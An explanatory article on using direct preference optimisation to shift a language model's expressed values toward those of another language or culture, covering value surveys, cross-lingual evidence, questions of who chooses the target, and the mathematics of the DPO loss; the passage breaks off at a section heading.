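# Steering a language model's expressed values toward another culture with direct preference optimisation

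## Expressed values and how training sets them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. People ask these models for advice, which involves setting priorities. For example, a model that helps someone choose between two jobs has to weigh pay, family and free time. These priorities can differ between models, and between languages within one model. Further training can also change them on purpose. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one answer in each pair over the other. Researchers have used DPO to shift a model's answers from those usual in one language toward those usual in another. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results may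 not carry over to those systems.

*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how two models answered when asked whether they would rather work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks and keep their work-life balance. LLaMA-2, a model from the American company Meta, answered in English that it would delegate. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, answered in Chinese that it would work overtime, because finishing the task was part of its responsibility. Neither answer is a mistake. Because both the model and the language differed, the example cannot show which one caused the difference in the answers.

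Neither program has working hours or a home to go to, so the first-person wording doesn't describe its actual circumstances. But the English answer puts free time above duty, and the Chinese answer does the reverse. A model's *expressed values* are the priorities that show in what it says or chooses, whether or not it holds them inwardly. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, similarly uses "value" for any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. The researchers judge this from patterns in the responses. If a user complains of a poor fit with their role at work and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, they count that as valuing personal agency. Advice to treat the poor fit as a chance to build new skills would count as valuing professional growth.

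A model can express values by naming them or by acting on them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses separate tasks to test each. In one, the model rates ten values according to whether advice to a user should encourage them (+1), discourage them (−1) or do neither (0). In another, it writes the advice. A model might rate tradition +1 and then give advice that ignores it, so checking whether training has changed a model's values requires looking at both.

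The overtime question is a *value-eliciting question*, one whose answer depends on what one thinks is important rather than on facts or skill. Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain the distinction by treating a model's parameters as a mixture of value-decisive and value-agnostic factors. Arithmetic draws on reasoning ability and hardly involves the value-decisive factors, while the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, depends on them heavily. These factors are difficult to find among billions of parameters, so researchers infer them from the model's answers. They need many answers, because even a question as broad as "What is the meaning of life?" brings out only some kinds of value.

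Questions of fact and questions of value are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Whether to take an experimental vaccine depends on medical evidence, but also on how one weighs personal choice against protecting others. Huang and colleagues had a language model sort 700,000 Claude conversations from February 2025 by whether the replies rested mainly on facts or needed significant interpretation. The model classed 308,210 (44%) as subjective, and human reviewers found its sorting 94% accurate on a sample. A change in expressed values could therefore affect a large share of ordinary use, well beyond moral puzzles.

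### From probabilities to a default

A model does not keep a stored answer to the overtime question. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y, which consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

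Suppose that after the words "I would rather" a model gives "delegate" a probability of 0.6 and "work", as in "work overtime", a probability of 0.3. If the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the model will choose delegating about twice as often as overtime, but it will still choose overtime regularly. In this sense, an expressed value is a tendency to give some answers more often than others. Steering the model means moving probability from one group of answers to another. In this example, swapping the two probabilities would be enough, and the model would not need to learn any new words or facts.

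Training sets these probabilities in stages. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights so that each token becomes more probable given the ones before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a much smaller set of example answers for the model to imitate. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure and proposes an alternative. In the usual procedure, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these picks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to favour answers with a high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation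 (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues see the purpose of this last stage as selection. They write that a model should learn about a misconception that half of all people share, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Something similar holds for values. A broad body of text includes writing by people who put duty above leisure and by people who do the reverse, so a model trained on it can give either answer to the overtime question. SFT and preference training then considerably influence which answer a user sees.

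The resulting default leans toward the English-speaking world, which the training data and human feedback could explain. English is the most common language in the text behind most large models, so the assumptions of English-language writers start out with a high probability. The people who write example answers and compare outputs then add their own judgement. A labeller who assumes that adults choose their own careers may mark down an answer that defers to parents, and may see this as a matter of quality rather than values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe current models as predominantly Anglocentric, and name crowd-sourced annotation and uneven preference training as possible sources of difference between models and languages.

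Even developers do not yet know how much each stage contributes. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, and that the text in some languages may contain an unusual amount of professional writing, with the values that go with it. But Anthropic does not yet know which properties of its data are responsible. An Anglocentric default also need not match what the average American or Briton thinks, since the people who write web text and the labellers are not a random sample of any country.

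### Four instruments for describing values

A claim that a model has moved toward Chinese values requires a description of those values that is independent of the model. Experimenters mostly take one from social science, where researchers have spent decades building questionnaires to compare people and countries. These questionnaires may not work as well on models.

The largest of these projects is the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and has covered 120 countries in seven waves. Its 2017 to 2021 questionnaire requires interviewers to read each question exactly as written and explain that no answer is right or wrong. In one item close to the overtime question, respondents rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time". King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023) reports that 82% of respondents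 in China and 28% in the United States agreed.

That gap resembles the one between the two model answers, but the countries don't divide neatly into East and West. Of the 24 compared, Japan had the lowest agreement, at 10%, while 56% of Norwegians agreed. National averages also hide a lot of disagreement. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry for the American data file, lists 690 respondents who agreed, 1,202 who disagreed and 686 who did neither. These are raw counts, not weighted to be representative, but they show that Americans hold a range of opinions on this question.

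The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed a selection of the survey's questions into a map with two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and indicates how free individuals are from family obligations when they plan their lives. Trust in other people belongs at the self-expression end, and its questionnaire item offers the choices "Most people can be trusted" and "Need to be very careful". Each country is a point on the map, and researchers can also plot a model's answers and measure their distance from China or the United States. The map doesn't use the item about putting work first, so a model could reverse its answer on overtime without moving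 on the map.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values starts from individuals. It holds that people everywhere recognise the same broad values but rank them differently. The common version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A later refinement has 19. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. A person who ranks tradition high, for example, tends to rank stimulation low. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short portraits of others and rate how much each person is like them. Cahyawijaya and colleagues turned the portraits into direct questions for models, such as "How important is it for you to honor the traditional practices of your culture?"

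Schwartz's values can also be used to compare people and models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores World Values Survey respondents on the ten values, groups those with similar profiles into types, and then places models in the same space. The human data fix the coordinates, so adding a model does not move the earlier ones.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, developed his dimensions to compare countries, using surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. There are now six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. One item asks respondents to imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of having enough time for their personal or home life. A high rating counts toward individualism. Hofstede's method computes each index from the average answers of a whole sample, so it can score a country but not a single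 respondent. To score a language model, a researcher therefore has to treat repeated runs of the same model as if they were a population.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is narrower and measures what people treat as a moral matter. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists built it around care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one item, respondents rate how far they agree that all children need to learn respect for authority. In another part, they rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to judging right and wrong. The questionnaire can detect a difference between two people who agree that obedience is useful but disagree about whether disobedience is immoral. A question about work and leisure would miss that difference.

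All of these instruments reduce values to a few numbers. Cahyawijaya and colleagues object that so few dimensions are unlikely to give a full picture of a model's values, and they wrote their own questions from a list of 87 values collected across several such studies. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, objects more fundamentally that instruments help to create what they observe, so a benchmark shapes what a model appears to be. The cultural map lends this some support. The survey's own account of the map describes the movement toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", a value judgement that many respondents would reject. The choice of instrument also affects the target. Aiming for China's position on the map may mean training a model toward different things than aiming for a Chinese profile of Schwartz's values.

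### The task

Steering aims to change the weights of a starting model, π₀, which expresses certain *source values*, so that the trained model, π₁, expresses a set of *target values*. For a value-eliciting question x, π₁(y | x) should be higher than π₀(y | x) when the answer y puts the target values first, and lower when y puts the source values first. For any other prompt, the two models should give nearly the same probabilities.

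Prompting and activation steering can change a model's expressed values without changing its weights. A user can tell the model to answer as a person from Shanghai would, but the effect depends on keeping that instruction in the prompt. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal states, and whoever runs the model has to add it on every run. A change to the weights needs neither the instruction nor the vector, and every copy of the changed model includes it.

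Defining what the training should leave unchanged is harder than defining what it should change. Clearly, the model should still do arithmetic and write code as well as before, and it should reply to an English question in English. It may give more weight to family duty in advice about a job offer, but it should not change what it says about tax rates. Style is harder to classify. If the target answers are shorter and warmer than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model's answers shorter and warmer too. Cahyawijaya and colleagues class wording and style as value-agnostic, which would make this change a side effect. But Anthropic counts brevity and warmth among the values that Claude expresses, which would make it part of the shift in values.

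## What counts as the values of a language

A plan to make a model express "Chinese values" can have at least three targets. One is the answers that models already give when a user writes in Chinese. Another is the answers that people in China give in surveys. A third is a list, published by a government or other institution, of values it wants people to hold. The choice affects how much work the training takes. A researcher can collect thousands of Chinese-language answers from a model quickly and cheaply. Surveys, however, yield ratings instead of advice, and someone has to turn an official list into examples.

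For China, researchers use a list of 12 values known as the Chinese Social Values. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into values for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony), for society (freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law) and for the person (patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness). Many of these words would fit an American list just as well, so their meaning depends on how someone applies them. Xu and colleagues had a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write dilemmas around topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. One option in each dilemma upholds a value on the list, and the other sacrifices it for short-term or personal gain. The tested models then rated how closely the option upholding the value resembled what they would choose.

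Three of the four models scored higher on support for the official list in English than in Chinese. If the list described the answers that models give in Chinese, the Chinese scores should have been higher. Mistral-7B, a French model trained mainly on English text, scored 88.06 in English and 63.55 in Chinese, though this large gap may partly reflect poor Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 93.69 in English and 89.02 in Chinese, and the American LLaMA-8B scored 88.52 and 87.53. Only Qwen2.5-32B scored higher in Chinese, by less than a tenth of a point. Training any of the other three to answer in English as it does in Chinese would, if anything, make its answers support the list less.

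The averages also hide differences between the 12 values. *Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the test and found that models supported patriotism more in Chinese, but prosperity and dedication less.

Survey answers also differ from the official list. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey found it easier than Americans did to justify taking government benefits illicitly, which conflicts with the listed values of integrity and the rule of law. A model that matched the survey on this question would move away from the list.

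Most of the experiments on steering with DPO use a model's own Chinese answers as the target. To conclude that the result resembles Chinese people, one needs three premises:

1. A model expresses different values in different languages.
2. The values it expresses in a language match those of the people who speak it.
3. Those people share one set of values, which can serve as the target.

If only the first is true, training can still shift the model's answers, but the only reason to call the new answers more Chinese is the language they came from.

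### Do a model's values change with the language?

In July 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Anthropic's chat service. Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, and the researchers condensed values that tend to appear together into four axes. Because Hindi speakers may ask about different things than Russian speakers, the researchers also controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

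Claude's answers still differed by language. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where Claude more often joked and affirmed the user's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

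These axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values, and much of what they capture is manner, such as whether a reply is encouraging or exacting. They don't measure whether Claude puts family duty above a career more often in Arabic than in English. Claude also did the labelling, so if it reads Hindi differently from Russian, that would affect the result.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested moral verdicts more directly. They gave 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the same scenarios in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and asked whether an action was acceptable. On scenarios originally written in English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Chinese verdicts 21% of the time and from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time. Bad translation does not seem to be the main cause. The researchers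 checked a sample with a program that compares meaning across languages, and the versions of each scenario were similar in meaning.

Some of these differences may have little to do with values. In one scenario, a person stops exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. A model accepted this reason in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it rejected the reason on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively, and in Hindi it gave no usable verdict. The Arabic answer looks more like a misreading than a view common among Arabic speakers. Models are also sensitive to wording within a single language. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found that the tone of a prompt alone could move a model as far on the cultural map as real countries are from each other.

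The first premise is true, but a difference between two languages can include mistakes and noise as well as priorities, and DPO would train on all three.

### Do they match the speakers' values?

One of the tests that Farid and colleagues used, UniMoral, has dilemmas and judgements collected separately from speakers of each language. It contains 194 dilemmas per language and counts the majority's choice as correct. Farid and colleagues scored the models with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the models' choices match people's more closely. If writing to a model in a language brought out the values of that language's speakers, the scores should be high in every language. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

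A low score can mean that a model has different values from the speakers or that it handles their language badly. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family did much better in Arabic and Hindi than smaller ones, which is some evidence for the second explanation, but Google's Gemma 4 family showed no such steady improvement with size. Whatever the cause, someone who used these models' Hindi answers as a target for steering would be training toward many choices that most Hindi speakers in the sample did not make.

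Another test contains scenarios that Chinese annotators wrote and judged in Chinese. Models agreed with the annotators most when they answered in Russian, with a score of 0.51, although the paper's introduction lists English as the highest-scoring language. English, Chinese and Spanish followed closely. Contrary to what one would expect, the models' Chinese answers matched the annotators' judgements no better than their answers in other languages did.

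The reasons that models give also vary less across languages than one might expect. Farid and colleagues used a second model to sort Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning came first. The Chinese explanations did not clearly emphasise harmony or the group. The researchers also checked whether the moral concerns of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas predicted the models' choices. They found no significant link for Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, but with 194 dilemmas per language they could have missed a weak one.

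A model that learned to write Chinese from Chinese text may not express Chinese values in its Chinese answers. Farid and colleagues could examine this in OLMo-2-32B because its training data is public. They searched that data for passages with the same wording as the model's answers. For Chinese answers, about 89% of the matching web documents were in Chinese, and most came from Chinese cultural sources. The model's wording therefore matches local text, but local text did not reliably produce local judgements. The evidence is limited, because OLMo-2 learned mostly from English and a match in wording does not show that a document caused an answer.

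Haslett and colleagues compared models with people in China and the United States. They chose ten models from each country and gave them the 36 items of the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 items from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, both without a stated nationality and in the role of a Chinese or an American person. The human answers came from about 500 people per country for the Moral Foundations items and more than 2,300 per country for the World Values Survey items.

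The researchers measured how similar the pattern of a model's ratings was to each person's, after adjusting for the tendency to give high or low ratings throughout. This measure is equivalent to a correlation, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese-made models. Using a person's own language raised the model's similarity to that person by 0.042, and giving the model the person's nationality raised it by 0.038. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the gains from language and nationality were 0.017 and 0.014.

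Much of the gap comes from a few subjects. Models and Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about care, which Chinese participants rated only average. Models and Americans were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Some models refused to answer questions on subjects such as abortion, so the survey comparison without a stated nationality leaves out five of the 20.

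Asking in another language can even move a model's answers away from the values of that language's speakers. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the moral questionnaire to four models in eight languages. Haslett and colleagues point out that the models rated purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. Other research, however, has linked a Western slant in models to low purity ratings.

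A questionnaire may not predict what a model tells someone who needs advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the study compared these scores with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and the gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. These figures are rough, since the two scoring models agreed only moderately and each dilemma was matched to only one survey item. But the difference is in the same direction as in the questionnaire results. The second premise fails as a general rule, and for Chinese in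 particular.

### Does a country have one set of values?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as how to talk to one's mother or what to say in a wedding toast. For each request, participants chose their favourite of four replies. One was a model's default reply, and the other three took opposite sides on some dimension of values or struck a balance. For 70% of the requests, that dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. A secular or self-expressive reply scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. The researchers averaged these scores for each participant, leaving out choices of the default reply.

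In all five countries the averages clustered around the balanced position, but many people in each country fell clearly on either side of both axes. Someone steering a model toward Indian preferences on these requests would find little difference between Indian and French preferences, and a lot of disagreement among Indians.

Countries do differ on some questions. The cultural map is based on questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that requests for travel tips or writing help don't bring out those differences. A national target makes more sense for the survey question about putting work first, on which China and the United States were far apart, than for a wedding toast. Even on the work question, nearly one in five Chinese respondents did not agree with the majority.

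A country's average answers can describe its own people poorly. Haslett and colleagues found that, on the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants.

Models vary much less than people do. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, and nearly all of their English answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the participants scored within the models' range. The models varied a little more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some of them turned more traditional and survival-oriented in Hindi. For example, when asked in English to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity. In Hindi, it stressed that Wikipedia is free, accurate and saves time.

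The Hindi result is the clearest sign in this study that changing the language can move a model away from its default. It does not show that the model's Hindi answers match Indians' values, because the Indian participants, like the other participants, clustered around the balanced replies. Training toward a model's traditional Hindi answers could therefore replace one lopsided set of answers with another.

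The researchers also released a separate dataset, Community Alignment, which keeps some of this disagreement. It contains 233,319 comparisons between replies, made by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and two thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so a developer can see where people disagree.

A language is also rarely spoken in only one country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with survey respondents in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, and in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish. English is an extreme case. On the scale that Jeripity Venkata built from survey answers, the United States is further from Nigeria, where English is the official language, than from China. The United States scores 3.52, China 2.55 and Nigeria 1.94.

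### Language as an imperfect proxy

Steering may not need all three premises to be exactly true. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so the Chinese answer only needs to differ from the English one in the right direction. If it is a little closer to what Chinese people say, training toward it would help, even if the trained model's answers were still far from the average Chinese respondent's. Model answers can also be generated for any question and in any quantity, while no survey contains thousands of paragraphs of advice.

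Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, offer some support for this view. They gave Hofstede's survey to six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and added up how far each model was from China on the six dimensions. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese reduced the total distance by 15.2%. GPT-4.1 came close to China when it answered in Chinese. The small gains that Haslett and colleagues measured are also in the direction this view predicts.

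The 15.2% reduction from changing the language is small. It lowers the average distance per model from about 225 points to 191, and Luther and Brown count a model as strongly aligned with a country only at 90 or less. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every kind of prompt. Telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people reduced the distance by 29.8%, almost twice as much as changing the language. The survey questions were also about "the average person" instead of the model itself, so the answers may partly reflect what the models know about China rather than what they would advise.

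The direction of the shift also differs between models. Jeripity Venkata compared prompts in English and in the user's language, with the user's country stated in both. In the native language, Claude's advice became more collectivist by 0.14 points, and Gemini's became more individualist by about the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. A researcher who used Claude's native-language answers as targets would therefore steer a model in the opposite direction from one who used Gemini's.

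Farid and colleagues decline to treat language as a direct proxy for culture, and the evidence supports them. Language is a usable proxy only for a particular model and set of questions, and only after someone has checked the model's answers against human data. Without that check, "the answers this model gives in Chinese" is a safer description of the target.

### The risk of stereotyping

A model can move toward a popular image of a country instead of the values its people hold. Japan is the clearest case in Jeripity Venkata's study. Its respondents scored 4.07 for individualism, the highest of the ten countries, partly because they accept divorce and are not very religious. But all three models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than the survey would suggest, by 0.43 points on average. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the training text contains an older picture of Japan as hierarchical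 and group-minded. An evaluator who judged the models by whether their Japanese answers "seemed Japanese" might count this error as a success.

Models also tend to understate differences, both between countries and among people within a country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when researchers tell models to answer as people from a given country, the answers don't reach that country's position on the cultural map and vary much less than real people's answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models understate how much societies differ, even when the prompts are in local languages.

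Training can make this worse. If a dataset contains one "Chinese" answer per question and always marks it as the better one, it leaves out disagreement among Chinese people before DPO starts. A user in Shanghai who puts leisure first would then get advice that treats that preference as foreign.

### Who may choose the target

One option is to let a government define the values of a language. Haslett and colleagues note that China already requires domestic models to embed socialist values, so companies there cannot freely choose a target. An official list has the advantage that anyone can read and criticise it. But the Chinese government has no authority over Chinese speakers in Singapore, and citizens who disagree with the list have to use the same models as everyone else.

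Surveys give ordinary people more influence, but respondents described their own attitudes and were not asked how an assistant should advise others. Someone may believe that work comes first and still want a model to lay out both options. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people compare actual replies. Anthropic similarly writes that deciding how Claude's values should vary by language would mean weighing the views of speakers of those languages, and that it does not yet know what variation they want. Even with good data of this kind, someone would have to decide how much weight to give a minority. Farid and colleagues warn against treating the human judgements in their own work as the one correct moral position for a community.

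Users could also choose the values themselves. This would best respect disagreement within a country, but many people will never change a setting, so a developer still has to choose the default. At present, developers make most of these decisions. Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people write the principles companies use to train their models, so the models may reflect those groups' perspectives.

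Most DPO experiments use a model's own answers in another language as the target, and these have the weakest claim to count as that language's values. They are a by-product of whatever text and training the developer happened to use in that language, and neither a government nor the public has chosen them. They are an acceptable target for testing whether values can be moved, but matching them would be a poor reason to release the steered model to the public.

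The same objection applies to keeping the model's default values, however. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have pulled them toward American answers, because avoiding harm is close to care, which Americans rate more highly than Chinese participants do. They warn that AI could export American liberal norms. A company that knows this and leaves its model unchanged is still choosing which values people in Lagos or Delhi encounter when they ask for advice.

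This doesn't mean the company should aim for the national average instead. The largest gaps in Jeripity Venkata's study, about 1.8 points each, concerned arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage. Closing them would mean advising more women to accept a match or give up work because others in their country think they should. A woman who asks a model about this may be asking because she disagrees. A developer could instead train the model to set out both traditional and secular considerations. Preferences centred roughly on such answers in all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. People may not actually prefer these answers, though, because someone who picks the traditional reply half the time and the secular reply the other half also averages out in the middle.

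## How direct preference optimisation works

Once someone has chosen a target, DPO needs examples of it. Each example is a *preference pair*, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the overtime question, the chosen answer might be to work late and the rejected one to delegate. DPO measures every change in the model against the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model.

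Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the older procedure, reinforcement learning with a reward model. Most of the method's weaknesses follow from this derivation, which needs only exponentials and natural logarithms.

### Turning choices into scores

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), called its reward. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

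p(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score 1 point higher than B's gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a score 3 points higher gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

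The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all answers to a prompt fit on a single scale, which is a strong assumption about values. In some groups, most people prefer an answer that puts duty first to one that puts leisure first, most prefer leisure to family, and most prefer family to duty. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

### Adding a penalty

A model that simply maximised reward would give the top-scoring answer every time. It could also drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training examples. The older procedure therefore looks for the model π that maximises

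average reward of π's answers − β × KL(π, πref)

where πref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β (beta) is the price of moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β holds the model more loosely.

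This problem has an exact solution. Define a new model

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the quantity to maximise cancels πref and leaves β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence cannot be negative, so the best π is π*.

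The ideal model therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose the reference model gives "delegate" a probability of 0.6, "work overtime" 0.3 and all other answers 0.1. Suppose also that "work overtime" has a reward of 0.1 and every other answer has a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for "work overtime" is exp(1) = 2.72, and its probability after rescaling is 0.54. With β = 0.01, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the probability rises above 0.999.

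### Removing the reward

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000 to the power of 100 possible answers of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum because choices in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. The probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one becomes

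σ(β [log π\*(chosen)/πref(chosen) − log π\*(rejected)/πref(rejected)])

where π\*(chosen) is short for π\*(chosen | x). The reward has disappeared from the formula. DPO now puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and adjusts its weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the DPO loss:

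loss = −log σ(β [log π(chosen)/πref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/πref(rejected)])

For each pair, DPO computes a loss from the log-probabilities of both answers under both models. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The model generates no new text during training, which makes DPO much simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

The gap in square brackets measures how far the model has moved toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since training began. At the start, π and πref are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693 for any β. With β = 0.1, a gap of 10 gives a loss of −log σ(1) = 0.313. With β = 0.01, the same loss requires a gap of 100.

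A gap of 10 means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold. If both answers have 100 tokens, small changes can produce this gap, with each chosen token becoming about 5% more probable and each rejected token about 5% less. For a gap of 100, each chosen token would become about 65% more probable and each rejected token about 39% less.

### What a training step does

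At each step, training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. For one pair, that direction is

β × σ(−β × gap) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable. The factor σ(−β × gap) sets the strength of this change. It is 0.5 at the start, shrinks toward 0 as the gap grows, and rises toward 1 if the model moves the wrong way on a pair, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's text could degenerate.

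| Gap | Loss, β = 0.1 | Factor, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.01 | Factor, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

A smaller β is looser in the sense that the push weakens more slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 50, the push has almost vanished with β = 0.1, but has lost only a quarter of its strength with β = 0.01.

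But β also multiplies the whole expression, so a smaller value shrinks every gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that, at a fixed learning rate (the setting that scales every training step), a very small β can therefore leave the model closer to its starting point than a moderate β does. Optimisers that rescale gradients by their recent size, such as the one Rafailov and colleagues used, should offset part of this effect.

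Papers also describe β in opposite ways. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data, whereas most researchers treat it as a stronger constraint on how far the model moves from its starting point. Both descriptions have a basis in the formula, so comparing experiments requires the actual value of β.

Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001, but raised β to 0.5 for summarising posts. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used a β of 0.1 to train a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness, but their learning rate was ten times as high. Models trained with the same β can therefore move very different amounts from their starting points.

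### Any difference can lower the loss

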